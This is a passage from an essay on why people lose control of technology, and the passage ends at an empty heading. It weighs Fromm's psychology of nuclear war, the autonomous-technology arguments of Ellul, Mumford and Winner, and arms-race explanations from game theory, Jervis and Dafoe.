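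Fromm's evidence consisted mostly of impressions. He pointed to the killings in films and comic strips, the thrill of a fatal crash in a motor race, and expressions such as "thrilled to death". He quoted the *Manifesto of Futurism* (1909), in which the Italian poet Marinetti praised war and called a racing car more beautiful than a Greek statue. He also cited a New Yorker cartoon in which a shop assistant recommends a perfume because it smells like a new sports car. These examples show that violence and machines excite people, but not that people who enjoy a thriller are indifferent to whether they and their children survive.

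His other evidence was the lack of protest, which he said shows how far people have already gone towards death. This argument is circular, because he introduced the love of death to explain why people did not protest and then used their silence to prove that they love death.

There were also simpler explanations for people's failure to protest, including the feeling of powerlessness Fromm had described in 1937. A father who loves his children and dreads nuclear war will still stay at home if he thinks a demonstration is useless. He may also trust deterrence to keep the peace, or think a war unlikely. Fromm had to show that these explanations were not enough without a love of death, but he did not examine them one by one.

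Fromm had a practical reason for preferring his theory to Freud's. He argued that people who think everyone is a wolf by nature have little reason to resist the wolves. He hoped that people who noticed their own attraction to death would be shocked into a healthier reaction and feel disgust for leaders they had admired. But many people who are shocked by nuclear weapons still do not know what to do next, and the essay offers them little help.

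### Six comments and a reply

The Quakers invited six people to comment on the essay and printed their comments, followed by Fromm's reply. Hans Morgenthau, a political scientist at the University of Chicago, thought Fromm was looking for the causes of war in the wrong place. When someone asked Francis I of France why he was always at war with Charles V of Austria, he is supposed to have answered that they both wanted the same thing, Italy. In Morgenthau's view, Russia's rulers had wanted to dominate Poland for two centuries, whatever their personalities, and other rulers had either fought them over it or struck a bargain. Statesmen keep the peace by finding such bargains. If nuclear weapons had made this method too risky, the world would have to become a single state. Morgenthau thought psychology couldn't help with either task and distracted people from both.

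The theologian Paul Tillich agreed that clashes between centres of power cause wars, while people's destructive tendencies merely take advantage of them. He added that nuclear war would destroy the powers that fought it. He could therefore imagine governments agreeing, openly or silently, not to use nuclear weapons even in a war.

In his reply, Fromm said he was close to both men. He had written about psychological causes as only one part of the explanation, he said, and should have written that they make war possible. He argued that war would lose its human basis if everyone loved life and thought independently. He blamed his original title, "On the Psychological Causes of War", for the misunderstanding and changed it.

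This is a bigger concession than he seems to have realised. If rivalry starts wars and the love of death only helps to supply people willing to fight them, a government of life-loving people could still end up in an arms race. Menninger's comment describes how people who fear being weak come to believe that strength will protect them, and how nations act on this belief by building armies and eventually nuclear weapons. He pointed out that most supporters of the American nuclear force sincerely wanted to avoid a nuclear catastrophe.

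Fromm complained that Menninger had misread him, and he had a point. Menninger had accused him of dividing humanity into two species, the good and the bad, although Fromm had called most people mixtures. But Fromm never dealt with the paradox of people who rely on deadly weapons to stay alive. In his essay he distinguished the love of death from "reactive" hostility, by which people defend their lives against a threat. Most supporters of deterrence seem to belong in the second category.

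The sociologist Pitirim Sorokin asked how an instinct, which ought to be fairly constant, could explain why the amount of killing varies so much from one period to another. The objection only partly applies, because Fromm had denied that the love of death is a fixed instinct. But he agreed that his theory could not explain why the twentieth century had been so murderous. He attributed this to modern weapons, which science had made far more destructive. On this account, technology lets people with the same failings as their ancestors do far more harm through bad decisions, even if it makes none of those decisions for them.

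Jerome Frank, a psychiatrist at Johns Hopkins University, admired the essay as a powerful sermon. He regarded the two character types as a literary exercise until somebody tested them. He also wondered how Fromm knew that people in pre-industrial societies had loved death less, given that massacres go back to the beginning of history.

Fromm answered that the bombing of cities from Hamburg to Nagasaki had left vast numbers of people unmoved, whereas sixty years earlier people across the Western world had been indignant about the Dreyfus case, in which one French officer was wrongfully convicted. The comparison is unfair to his own time, because Dreyfus was a single named man and Fromm did not discuss how the same Europeans felt about the people their armies killed in the colonies.

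Frank's most important objection was that behavior depends on group standards. He believed that most of the SS men who burned children alive were by nature interchangeable with the Hindus who followed Gandhi and refused to use violence, and that they acted differently because their groups expected different things of them. Fromm conceded that most people could behave like devils or saints depending on these standards. But if so, character explains little about the majority, whose silence was what had puzzled Fromm.

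Frank (1970) took the point further in *Can Modern Civilization Escape Self-Destruction?*, an essay in a volume honouring Fromm. He wrote that hundreds of thousands of people starved to death during the siege of Leningrad because the taboo against eating human flesh was stronger than the instinct to survive. Groups can restrain people in this way, but they can also lead them to kill. Frank thought altruism was probably a greater threat to human survival than aggression, because people are remarkably willing to die and kill for a nation or an idea. They come to see the enemy as less than human, and no victory is complete while anyone still holds the enemy's beliefs. The people he describes would risk a nuclear war out of devotion to something they love, which is almost the opposite of Fromm's diagnosis.

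Thomas Merton, a Trappist monk and writer, was the one commentator who fully accepted the analysis. He thought the conquest of matter is an illusion if people subject themselves more completely to matter in the process. Merton was thinking mainly of American affluence, and he partly blamed its frustrations for what he called the death-wish of the country's warfare and culture. Fromm was delighted with the comment and agreed that abundance becomes a curse when people treat it as an end in itself.

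### How Fromm's theory could be tested

When Fromm published the two essays, he did not know how many people loved death or whether their politics differed from anyone else's. In footnotes to both, he proposed a survey to find out. Researchers would write a questionnaire that could tell necrophilous from biophilous people and give it to a representative sample of Americans. They would work out how common each type was and whether it was linked to attitudes to war and peace, education, social status or other factors. They would then use small groups to study what changes a person's orientation. Frank welcomed the idea and wanted the survey carried out in several countries.

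Such a survey could support part of his theory if it found that people with a strong attraction to death also favoured larger arsenals, even after allowing for age, party and how threatened they felt. But it would mainly describe supporters of nuclear weapons, and Fromm was trying to explain the people who didn't support them.

To test Fromm's explanations of inaction, researchers would need to compare people who act against nuclear war with people who are equally worried about it but do nothing. If the active ones turned out to love life more, the result would support Fromm's essays of the 1960s. If they differed mainly in believing that their actions could have some effect, his 1937 account of felt powerlessness would be enough to explain the difference. The remedies would also differ, because people who think protest is useless need evidence that it can work, which a greater love of life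 would not give them.

### The war that Fromm expected

In *The Present Human Condition*, Fromm called atomic war "the most likely possibility". He expected it either to destroy industrial civilisation and return the world to primitive farming, or to leave the victor ruling everyone by force. He thought it would make little difference whether that victor was Moscow or Washington.

About seventy years have passed since Fromm's forecast, and no government has used a nuclear weapon in war since 1945. This does not prove the forecast unreasonable, because unlikely things happen and Fromm gave neither a date nor a percentage. If the risk of nuclear war had been 1 per cent every year, the chance of avoiding one for seventy years would have been about 50 per cent (0.99^70). At 5 per cent a year, it would have been under 3 per cent. The absence of nuclear war is therefore strong evidence against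 a very high annual risk but only weak evidence against a low one, and even a low annual risk is serious when it continues for generations.

The argument of *May Man Prevail?* has held up less well. In Chase's summary, Fromm argued that the United States could either reach an understanding with the Soviet Union and disarm, or speed up an arms race that must end in all-out nuclear war. But the Soviet Union collapsed in 1991, before the two countries had either disarmed completely or fought a nuclear war. Fromm's case would have been harder to refute if he had called nuclear war a grave danger of the arms race rather than its inevitable result.

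Events since 1945 also count against the stronger version of Fromm's psychology. He thought that necrophilous people become historically important when circumstances let them gain power, as Hitler did. Many leaders in several countries could since have caused far more destruction than Hitler did, but none has used nuclear weapons since August 1945. So far this fits Tillich's suggestion better, since nuclear powers have lost or failed to win wars without using their most powerful weapons. The record does not show whether this was due to fear, moral restraint or luck.

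The failure of Fromm's forecast does not refute the weaker version of his view, that most people are too indifferent or too discouraged to do much about the danger, because people can neglect a risk for decades without a disaster happening. He also predicted that if governments avoided war, people under both capitalism and communism would become well fed, satisfied and increasingly like automatons over the next fifty or a hundred years. Soviet communism did not last long enough to test the prediction about communism, but the prediction about capitalism never depended on a war.

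## The view that technology follows its own course

Fromm explained people's helplessness mainly by what they believed and loved. Other critics of the 1950s and 1960s blamed technology itself, or the huge organisations that run it. If they were right, even sane and confident people would be about as helpless. Their thesis, autonomous technology, is that technology develops by its own logic and that people adapt to it. It goes further than technological determinism, the broader view that technology shapes society more than society shapes technology, because a determinist can still believe that people freely decide which machines to build.

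### Anders on a power without a master

The German philosopher Günther Anders, in *Reflections on the H Bomb* (1956), argued that people had acquired only the destructive half of the omnipotence they used to attribute to God, since they could reduce a world to nothing but not create one from nothing. He divided history into three periods and summed up each with a statement about death: all men are mortal, all men are exterminable, and mankind as a whole is exterminable. The second period began with the Nazi camps and the third with the bomb.

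Anders thought nobody was master of this power, partly because no one person would bring about its use. The explosion would follow a long chain of small steps by many people and agencies, and no single step would be the crucial one. Each specialist works conscientiously at his own task and sees nothing of the whole. Anders wrote that blaming him for lacking a conscience would be as meaningless as calling a hand cowardly. He thought computers made this worse because they compare gains with losses, which treats every loss as finite, and because their operators stop asking whether the goal is right.

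He also thought that human feeling had fallen behind human power. Goethe's Faust had boundless longings and limited means, and Anders called modern man an inverted Faust, who can make far more than he can imagine or feel. In his view, people have scruples about murdering one man, fewer about shooting a hundred, and none about bombing a city. They can mourn one victim but not a million. Larger crimes are therefore easier to commit, and Anders believed this had already happened under Hitler, when a man could be an extermination camp guard and a good father at home.

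Anders is more convincing about imagination than about agency. Roy Menninger likewise told Fromm that hardly anyone has a realistic idea of a megaton. But somebody has to order a nuclear attack, and that person knows roughly what the order means and matters much more to the outcome than anyone else involved. Anders's description fits the machinist who makes a valve for the missile better than it fits a president. He also gave no example of a computer that had taken a decision about war away from its owners.

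Anders complained that technology had outrun people's feelings, but unlike the other critics, he proposed expanding those feelings through repeated exercises in moral imagination. Although he admitted that emotional capacity might be fixed, he thought people could find out only by trying.

### Ellul and the one best method

The French sociologist Jacques Ellul made the most radical case for autonomous technology in *The Technological Society*, published in French in 1954. He wrote about what he called technique, which means all the methods people have developed by reason, in every field of life, that are the most efficient of their time. Machine tools, filing systems, advertising campaigns and ways of training athletes are all technique in this sense. The American political theorist Langdon Winner based much of his own account in *Autonomous Technology* (1977) on Ellul's and quoted him at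 length.

Ellul thought technique expands through people's choices without anyone intending the overall result. People take the goal as known and look for the best means, and once they can measure efficiency, the measurement determines their choice. The person who "chooses" only records which method did better, and Ellul wrote that "a machine could effect the same operation."

Adopting one method then leads people to adopt others. Ellul's example was electricity. Separate electrical networks cost more to run, make lines harder to route and cause technical difficulties, so every engineer wants to connect them. Large systems tie up so much money and labour that their managers have to plan to avoid surprises. A production plan is of little use if nobody buys the product, so the planners also use advertising to make people want it. Somebody then has to coordinate all these plans, and Ellul believed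 that only the state could.

Meanwhile, Ellul argued, people lose sight of their original goals. They still talk about happiness, liberty and justice, but they no longer ask what these words mean or what conditions they would require, and they use them to justify unrelated measures. Politicians keep the right to decide, but experts usually present them with one solution that looks reasonable. He concluded that "there can be no human autonomy in the face of technical autonomy".

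The weak point of this view is its claim that efficiency determines which methods we use. A method is efficient only by some measure. A city deciding between a motorway and a railway can compare them by cost per passenger, journey time, deaths or noise, and the ranking may change with the measure. Engineers can compare the two only after somebody has picked a measure. Ellul came close to seeing this. He wrote that when a man abandons an excellent method, he has merely found that it is less efficient "from another point of view". But somebody has to decide which point of view counts, and Ellul said that choice had disappeared.

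Winner points out that Ellul put human beings at every step of the process, desiring, thinking and deciding, though critics often attack him as if he had left them out. In Ellul's account, technique advances only by satisfying social needs, and it rests on middle-class ideals such as profit and comfort. He thought that living with technique had corrupted people's desires and decisions, including his own, and he wrote of the new man whom technique was producing, "that man is I".

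### Mumford's megamachine

Fromm took the word "megamachine" from the American historian Lewis Mumford, whose own theory was more political. The word means a society run as a machine with people as its parts. *Man and Machine in the 1960s* (Hong, 2004) describes a 1964 article in which Mumford distinguished two kinds of technology. Authoritarian technics centres on the system and requires uniformity, while democratic technics centres on people and leaves room for variety. He called the inventors of nuclear bombs and computers the "pyramid builders of our own age".

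Mumford saw the workforce that built the pyramids as a machine made of people. Its one serious weakness was that the workers could resist and disobey. He thought automation had finally removed this weakness, since the fewer people a system needs, the fewer can stop it by refusing to work. He concluded that the system was escaping all human control, including that of its own technical and managerial elite.

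Mumford's argument does not support his conclusion that the people at the top were losing control too. If a ruler replaces ten thousand workers who might strike with machines that cannot, the ruler takes power from the workers.

Mumford had been more hopeful in *Technics and Civilization* (1934), where he still wanted people to absorb the lessons of the mechanical realm. Hong attributes the change to the rise of cybernetics, computers and related sciences. By the 1960s Mumford wanted people to cut the system back until it left room for human purposes, and to be disobedient, more like Thoreau than like Marx. He liked to tell two stories. In one, John Glenn insisted on steering his spacecraft by hand when its automatic controls began to fail, and sent the message, "Let man take over!" In the other, a magazine reported that New Yorkers were "more alive than ever" during the power failure of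 1965.

Glenn could take over because the spacecraft's designers had given him manual controls. His story is a good argument for such controls, and it also shows that engineers can build them in. The blackout is weaker evidence, because one night without electricity is an adventure, but after a week there would be no clean water and little food. Winner had a similar doubt about Mumford's wish to revive an older tradition of small-scale craftsmanship, because the world that had supported that tradition was gone.

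### The technological imperative

Winner wrote *Autonomous Technology* to find out what truth there was in claims like these. He called the idea that technology follows its own course "patently bizarre", at least on the surface, but he found that the physicist Werner Heisenberg, the economist John Kenneth Galbraith and many other level-headed people had expressed versions of it.

Winner concluded that people who saw technology as following its own course had often noticed drift, or change that nobody planned. Nobody had planned for children to grow up with television, for example, and social scientists took almost thirty years to begin asking how it affected them. Winner denied that such results are simply accidents, because innovators expect a new technology to do more than they intend, welcome the good surprises, and seldom take precautions against the bad ones. He called this a "voluntary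 determinism", in which people are carried along by changes they did not choose, having agreed in advance not to ask where those changes lead.

Winner used the term "technological imperative" for a more rigid process. A device works only under certain conditions, and people who want the device have to supply them. A car is useless without factories, repair shops, fuel and highways. Winner quoted the historian David Landes on the same process in the industrial revolution. Textile machinery needed coal and steam engines, the engines needed iron, and making iron took more coal. Moving these goods led to the railway and the steamship, which needed still more iron and fuel. New technology can also create shortages. Hearts became scarce only once surgeons could transplant them.

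The conditions soon also become moral demands. Once people depend on electricity for most of what they do, they must have enough power stations, and anyone who opposes the next one seems to oppose light and heat. Winner compared having a technology to having a child, because one decision commits people to a long series of others, many of which they could not have foreseen.

Winner's imperative begins after people have adopted a technology, whereas Fromm's rule that whatever is technically possible ought to be done would push them to adopt it. Winner's imperative is also conditional, since people must have fuel only if they want to keep driving. As long as they do, the need for fuel is as real as any fact of engineering, and a government of any party would face it.

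### Reverse adaptation

Winner's other main idea is reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their ends to suit the means they have. They already have a tool and gradually come to want what it can do, whereas normally they would decide what they want and then look for a tool.

One of Winner's examples was the American college entrance examination. A computer scored the tests, so they could measure only what a student could express in pencil marks during a four-hour session. Many students in their last year of school spent most of their time practising for them. An official of the testing organisation said teachers were telling it that if the examination did not require writing, schools would not value writing and teachers would not demand it. Winner gave no figures for how far students' writing had declined, but a test meant to measure what students had learned had begun to determine what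 they learned.

Large organisations do the same on a bigger scale. After NASA, the American space agency, had put men on the moon, it proposed a space shuttle, new aircraft, expeditions to other planets and colonies in space. Winner noticed that the argument for each project was nearly the same, that the country should not let such a splendid team of people and equipment fall apart. He described the makers of military aircraft in the same way. In his account, the nation may not need a particular bomber at first, but it comes to need it because the firms need the contract and several cities need the firms.

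Organisations can also influence the public directly. Winner described power companies that spent millions advertising appliances that use a lot of electricity, while warning of an energy crisis. The companies helped create the demand and then used it as a reason to expand.

Winner therefore disagreed with Ellul, who expected the state to bring all the great technical systems under central control. Winner thought that organisations which had learned to protect their own purposes would be strong enough to resist. If he was right, advanced societies would end up with several powerful systems with different aims and nobody in charge of the whole.

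### Who does the wanting?

Neither a car nor a rocket programme can want anything, so it is literally false that the car wanted roads or that the rocket programme wanted a new mission. Winner wrote of systems that "seek" missions and "discover" crises, but he explained that he was describing the behaviour of large aggregates in which human beings are present, acting and thinking.

In most of his examples, the people involved are easy to identify. NASA's managers wanted to keep their programmes, aircraft workers wanted their jobs, and members of Congress wanted the workers' votes. Seymour Melman, who studied the American arms industry, objected to theories of autonomous weapons for this reason. In a passage that Winner quotes, he wrote, "Men may be captives, but only of other men." On this view, "technology wants" is shorthand for many human choices, and it is rather misleading because it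 doesn't identify the people who made them.

But a complete list of names would also leave something out. Suppose NASA had replaced all its managers in 1970. Their successors would have inherited the same launch sites, engineers and contractors, and would probably have asked for new missions too. If an outcome would be the same after a complete change of personnel, the situation of the people in charge explains it, not their characters. Winner asked "What governs?" instead of the usual "Who governs?" The Frailest Thing's *Reframing Technocracy* reprints the passage in which he asks whether certain conditions prevail no matter who holds power.

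The decisive factor in NASA's case seems to be that organisations try to survive, whether or not they work with technology. A charity that had cured its disease might also look for another one. Winner could count this as technology because he included organisations in the word, along with machines and methods. Ellul's "technique" was broader still. Definitions this wide make the claim that technology governs modern life much easier to defend, but also much less informative, since it is no longer clear what else could have governed it.

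The imperative is better evidence for autonomous technology than reverse adaptation is, because cars need fuel no matter who owns or manages them. In a later essay, *Do Artifacts Have Politics?*, Winner (1986) accepted that social and economic forces shape technologies, but objected that explaining everything by those forces implies that technical things do not matter at all. The need for fuel shows that they do matter, but it does not show that anyone had to build a society around the car.

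### Can the thesis be tested?

Ellul's version is very hard to test because any decision a society makes about a method counts as confirmation. On this view, if the society adopts the most efficient method, technique has prevailed, and if it rejects that method, it must have found another that is more efficient in some other respect.

Winner's version is more modest. He claimed only that important kinds of change do not fit the usual picture, in which people pick a goal and then a tool. He invited readers to send him lists of changes that people had truly chosen, and promised to reply "with a list in agreement". He also suggested a test, which he did not carry out. Someone could work out how much of the American federal budget, or of consumers' spending, goes to purposes that society chose for itself and how much to purposes that technical systems promoted for their own sake.

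The test would be difficult to carry out. An air force may sincerely want the bomber that its manufacturer is also lobbying for, and no budget shows what voters would have wanted if nobody had tried to persuade them. It would be simpler to see what happens to organisations that have finished their task or lost public support. Winner's own examples are mixed. NASA got its shuttle, but Congress cut the agency's budget, and nobody has yet flown to Mars. He also listed the American supersonic airliner among the projects promoted in this way, but Congress stopped funding it in 1971. Reverse adaptation is a real tendency, but a determined legislature can defeat it.

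### The charge of fatalism

Critics also say that the thesis discourages people from acting. Melman called it "self-defeating", because someone who believes that a Frankenstein weapons system controls him will not look for the officials who run it. The historians Gabrielle Hecht and Michael Thad Allen make a related point, that even if technology does not drive history, it matters that influential people believe it does. A minister who thinks nobody can stop a technology, for example, has no reason to try. Technology and Society's *Is the AI “Revolution” the Latest Example of Technological Change Driving History?* (2026) applies Hecht and Allen's point to artificial intelligence.

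The thesis can also serve as an excuse. Albert Speer, Hitler's minister of armaments, told the Nuremberg court that nothing could stop "unleashed technology and science" from destroying mankind, and in his memoirs he blamed the scale of the Nazis' crimes partly on technology. Winner rejected this defence. Speer had run the arms factories, so he had helped to unleash the technology he blamed.

Ellul denied that he was a fatalist. In his foreword to the American edition of *The Technological Society*, he said his forecast would fail if enough people recognised the threat and decided to change course. He thought people are most enslaved when they feel comfortably free, and that telling them what determines their lives is therefore a first step towards freedom. This is a fair answer to the charge that he wanted people to give up, but it leaves open what they should do next. It also fits badly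 with his claim that technique has already shaped what they desire.

Winner answered that modern societies suffer from "somnambulism (rather than determinism)", meaning that they are sleepwalking and could wake up. He compared new technologies to laws, because both settle how people will live for a long time. Yet people adopt technologies with hardly any debate, as if the founders of the United States had slept through the convention that wrote the Constitution. He suggested that ordinary people should help design the systems they will have to live with, and that those systems should be simple enough for non-experts to understand, easy to change later, and no more addictive than necessary.

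Winner admitted that such principles sounded utopian, mainly because existing technologies are already in place. The chemist Glenn Seaborg, who headed the US Atomic Energy Commission, had declared that people can tear technology down or modify it at will. Winner thought this was almost pure fantasy as a description, but he adopted it as a method. In what he called epistemological Luddism, a group agrees to do without some device or system for a time, without destroying it. They record what they miss, which habits break down and which needs turn out to be imaginary, and then decide whether to resume using it and on what terms. Winner also proposed leaving some failing systems unrepaired.

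Such experiments would test Winner's theory as well as treat the condition it describes. If people gave up television for three months and hardly missed it, they had been less dependent on it than they thought. If they all went back to it while complaining about it, that would support his theory. He suggested starting with the car, the television and the telephone, and a family or a town can try giving up devices like these on its own. A government cannot run the same trial with its nuclear missiles, because its rivals would still have theirs.

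## The view that rivalry forces the makers' hands

Another explanation of how makers lose control is rivalry between governments. Makers who would all prefer restraint may build a weapon anyway, because each fears that the others will. This explanation does not assume that technology has its own logic or that the makers' minds are disordered.

### Von Neumann's doubts about bans

In *Can we survive technology?*, the mathematician John von Neumann (1955) argued that the industrial world was running out of room. He had worked on the hydrogen bomb and sat on the US Atomic Energy Commission. He thought people had mostly used faster machines to operate over larger areas, because human reaction times had stayed the same. This expansion had absorbed the tensions that new technology created, as long as there was room for it. By 1955 weapons reached across the whole earth, and he thought existing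 nations would soon be as unstable in war as a country the size of Manhattan would have been in 1900.

Von Neumann called banning the worst inventions a "pseudosolution" because useful and harmful techniques lie so close together that nobody can separate them for long. Governments that tried to keep military science apart from open science succeeded for perhaps five years at a time. A ban on dangerous technology would have to last much longer and apply everywhere, since any country that broke it could gain a military advantage. He thought only a world authority could enforce such a ban, and that nations able to create that authority would already have solved the problem it was meant to address.

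Only this last argument is about rivalry. Von Neumann considered a different one most important, that prohibiting invention goes against the whole spirit of the industrial age. This is close to Fromm's complaint that people think they ought to do whatever is technically possible. Von Neumann expected people to accept a ban only after the disasters it was meant to prevent had happened.

Von Neumann would have preferred to abolish war, but he noted that the revulsion against it after 1918 had not survived a serious crisis twenty years later. The alternative he saw was "a long sequence of small, correct decisions", which would require patience, flexibility and intelligence. He was pessimistic about bans but thought people could influence the outcome.

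His claim about a world authority is too strong. Rivals can sometimes keep an agreement with nobody above them to enforce it. Game theory, which von Neumann helped found, shows this most clearly. It is the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose.

### Two governments and a weapon

Suppose two governments must each decide whether to build a new weapon without seeing what the other is doing. The table shows what each outcome is worth to the government making the choice.

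| | The rival restrains | The rival builds |
|---|---|---|
| **It restrains** | 3 | 0 |
| **It builds** | 5 | 1 |

If its rival holds back, a government gets 5 by building and 3 by holding back. If the rival builds, it gets 1 by building and 0 by holding back. Building is therefore the better choice whatever the rival does. The rival faces the same payoffs, so both build and get 1 each, although both would have got 3 by holding back. This is the Prisoner's Dilemma, and the result depends only on the order of the four payoffs. A government that was certain of its rival's restraint would still build to get the 5, so the dilemma doesn't require fear.

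But governments usually face such choices repeatedly. In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma* (1978), the political scientist Robert Jervis pointed out that building is the only rational response if they face the choice once, but not if it recurs indefinitely. Simple algebra shows how much they must value the future for restraint to be rational.

Suppose each government restrains as long as the other does, but builds for ever after once it catches the other cheating. Let w be the weight it gives to the next round compared with the present one, so that 3 in the next round counts as 3w now, and 3 in the round after that as 3w². Lasting restraint is then worth

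3 + 3w + 3w² + … = 3/(1 − w).

If the rival notices cheating after one round, the cheat gets 5 once and 1 in every later round, which is worth

5 + w + w² + … = 5 + w/(1 − w).

Restraint holds if the first sum is at least as large as the second. Multiplying both by 1 − w gives 3 ≥ 5 − 4w, so w must be at least 0.5. A government that cares at least half as much about the next round as about this one will keep the agreement.

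Now suppose that cheating goes unseen for three rounds. The cheat gets 5 three times before the payoff drops to 1, which is worth

5 + 5w + 5w² + w³/(1 − w).

The same steps give 3 ≥ 5 − 4w³, so w³ must be at least 0.5, and w must be at least about 0.79.

The threshold rises because the cheat enjoys the gains for longer and is punished later. Inspectors can therefore make an agreement hold by finding violations sooner, even if the rivals don't trust each other. A government with a weight of 0.7 would keep a treaty if inspectors caught cheats after one round, but not if they took two, because 0.7² is 0.49. Inspectors also have to avoid false alarms, since in this model one mistaken accusation ends cooperation for good.

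Repetition makes restraint possible but doesn't guarantee it. If each government expects the other to build in every round, building remains the best reply. The weight w also has to include the chance that there will be a next round. Von Neumann feared that even minor inventions in nuclear weapons could be decisive before the other side had time to devise a countermeasure. A government that believed this would expect to win before anyone could punish it. Inspection would restrain it only if inspectors found the work before the weapon was ready.

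### When only mistrust causes the race

Some rivals do not want to be the only one with the weapon. For them, the 5 in the table becomes 2, so building alone is worth less than mutual restraint. Each government then prefers restraint as long as the other also holds back, and builds only if it expects the other to build. Jervis calls this the Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who all eat well if they stay at their posts and trap a stag, but if one runs off after a rabbit, the others get nothing.

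In this game, mistrust alone can start a race. With these numbers, a government should restrain if it thinks its rival is at least 50 per cent likely to do so. But if restraining alone would be a catastrophe, worth −10 instead of 0, the threshold rises to 11 in 12, or about 92 per cent. Two governments that both want restraint, and are each 90 per cent sure the other will restrain, would then still build.

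Jervis thinks the fear of being exploited does most to drive rivals apart. He cites the American debate over the hydrogen bomb. Opponents of a crash programme thought the United States was far enough ahead to be safe even if the Soviet Union took the lead, while supporters thought a Soviet bomb would make catastrophe "all but certain". The two sides disagreed about how much danger the United States would face if it waited.

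Officials can also overlook the option of mutual restraint. Jervis quotes a 1903 British army memorandum about building a railway to Seistan, on the border between Persia and Afghanistan. The writer considered what would happen if Britain built one, if Russia built one and if both did. He concluded that building was the safer choice, but never mentioned the possibility that neither would build.

Reassurance can end a race between governments in the Stag Hunt but not in the Prisoner's Dilemma. The Cold War had elements of both. The National Security Archive (2021), introducing a collection of documents on the period, observes that neither superpower wanted to be inferior and that both sought a strategic advantage. A government that only wanted to avoid inferiority could have accepted equality, but one that wanted an advantage had reason to keep racing even if its rival stopped, as in the Prisoner's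 Dilemma.

### The security dilemma

Even a government that wants only safety can frighten its neighbours. A householder can bar his windows without endangering anyone else, but many of the things a government does to protect itself make other states less safe. Jervis calls this the security dilemma. Britain needed a large navy to keep its shipping lanes open, but the same navy could cut off Germany's trade and seize its colonies. Britain correctly saw Germany's new fleet as a weapon aimed at Britain, but often forgot how its own fleet looked to the Germans.

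Good intentions don't solve the problem, because a government cannot bind its successors. A rival has to consider what the next leader might do with the same ships.

In the nuclear arms race, defences alarmed the other side more than offensive weapons did. Deterrence requires each side to be able to retaliate, so one side's missile defences threaten the other's security and give it a reason to build more missiles. When Robert McNamara, the American secretary of defense, explained this to the Soviet premier, Alexei Kosygin, at a summit in June 1967, Kosygin was bemused, according to the National Security Archive.

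McNamara thought the United States and the Soviet Union were trapped in a cycle of action and reaction. Arms Control Wonk (2014) reprints a passage in which he said that whatever either side intended, its build-up would necessarily trigger a response from the other, and that even the realistic prospect of a build-up could do so. Yet in September 1967 the United States decided to build a limited missile defence. Time's *The Missing Card* quotes McNamara's warning of a "mad momentum" in the development of new weapons. It also quotes a Rand Corporation expert who thought the decision was mainly diplomatic. The expert said that a great power needs cards to play and that the United States had been missing this one.

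*The Theory of Games and the Problem of International Cooperation* argues that the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt are usually inadequate models of conflict between states, and that a security dilemma need not have the consequences people attribute to it. Real governments can choose how much to build, and can watch each other and negotiate as they build. The games show that reasonable governments could end up in a race nobody wants, but historical evidence is needed to show that any particular race happened this way.

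### Dafoe on competition between societies

In 2015, Allan Dafoe, a political scientist who later joined Google DeepMind, extended the argument from arms races to the history of technology. He wanted to explain why technology shows such steady long-term trends even though every invention, seen up close, depends on people's choices. In a 2025 interview with 80,000 Hours, he accepted the old saying that technology only opens a door, but added that "military–economic competition" forces people through it.

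In Dafoe's account, a group can ignore a new technology as long as nobody else gains much by using it. Once another group uses it to become richer or stronger, the first has to adopt it too or risk losing its resources to its rival. Over time, societies that use powerful technology spread at the expense of those that don't. Most of this happens without war, because people anticipate the competition and adapt beforehand, much as engineers test wings in a wind tunnel rather than learn from crashes.

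Ellul left open the question of who decides what counts as efficient. In Dafoe's theory, competition determines this, because a society that measures the wrong thing for too long may not survive.

Dafoe's main example is Japan under the Tokugawa shoguns, who ruled for about 250 years. As he tells it, the government gathered the gunmakers in one place, paid them not to make guns, and avoided most contact with foreigners. In 1853 the American naval officer Matthew Perry arrived with steamships and demonstrated his cannon. When the Japanese asked whether he would return with his ships, he said he would bring more. Within about fifteen years, reformers had overthrown the old order and set out to learn everything they could about Western industry.

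The Japanese case supports Dafoe's theory but also shows its limits. Competition eventually forced Japan to change, but for two centuries the country chose differently. Dafoe's interviewer, Rob Wiblin, suggested that the sea had protected Japan and that a state on the Asian steppe would have had far less freedom to choose.

Dafoe thinks competition explains broad patterns over long periods better than it explains the design of a particular machine, where ideas and individual decisions matter more. The pressure also depends on how intense the competition is. Wiblin objected that fear of invasion hardly affects Britain's housing policy, and Dafoe agreed that military competition has declined greatly in the modern era, though he thinks appeals to national security still have influence.

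The theory's claim about anticipation is hard to test. If a society adopts a weapon without facing a real threat, Dafoe can say that its leaders foresaw one. He concedes that someone else could just as well attribute their behaviour to an ideology of military greatness. Nuclear weapons also don't fit the theory very well. Most countries have never built them, and Germany and Japan became rich after 1945 without them, though both had American protection.

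### Races that begin at home

Another objection is that governments often arm because of pressure at home and use the rival mainly as an excuse. President Eisenhower, a former general, warned in 1961 about the influence of the "military-industrial complex", meaning the armed forces and the companies that supply them. A critic in The New York Review of Books complained that McNamara never used the term, despite seven years of struggling with the military bureaucracy. If the critic was right, explaining the arms race as action and reaction left out the people who profited from it.

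Some decisions about how many weapons to deploy seem to have had little to do with the enemy. In WGBH's *Nuclear vs. Conventional Deterrent in Europe*, an interviewee who took part in the decisions says planners took a very high figure for American nuclear weapons in Europe "out of the air". Later governments cut the number several times, and he saw no military rationale for any of the new totals.

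The best-known case of a false estimate is the "missile gap". In the late 1950s many American officials and politicians believed that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, and John F. Kennedy made this an issue in his 1960 presidential campaign. The highest estimates came from Air Force intelligence, and the Air Force stood to gain from a larger missile force. By the autumn of 1961 satellite photographs had shown that the Soviets had very few such missiles and that the United States was ahead.

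If the American build-up had simply been a response to Soviet missiles, this discovery should have slowed it. But in December 1962 McNamara told Kennedy to take the estimated requirement for strategic forces and "double it and buy it", because the estimates were so uncertain. Arms Control Wonk prints this conversation to show that McNamara had not always worried about action and reaction.

Defenders of the rivalry view can reply that such mistakes are possible only when there is a rival. American officials did not worry about British missiles. But the Soviet government kept its forces secret and Khrushchev boasted about them, so American planners had to guess at Soviet strength and preferred to guess high. A false estimate can then produce a real race, because the other side sees the new missiles without knowing that a mistake led to them. Jervis also allows for domestic pressure, saying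 that where a military-industrial complex makes arms attractive in themselves, cooperation becomes especially hard even for governments satisfied with the status quo.

I find this reply convincing about how races begin, but less so about their size.

Fear of a rival explains why a government wants a margin of safety, but it does not explain why the margin should be double the estimate, or why a military service that wants more missiles should be the one that counts the enemy's missiles.

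### Whose control is lost

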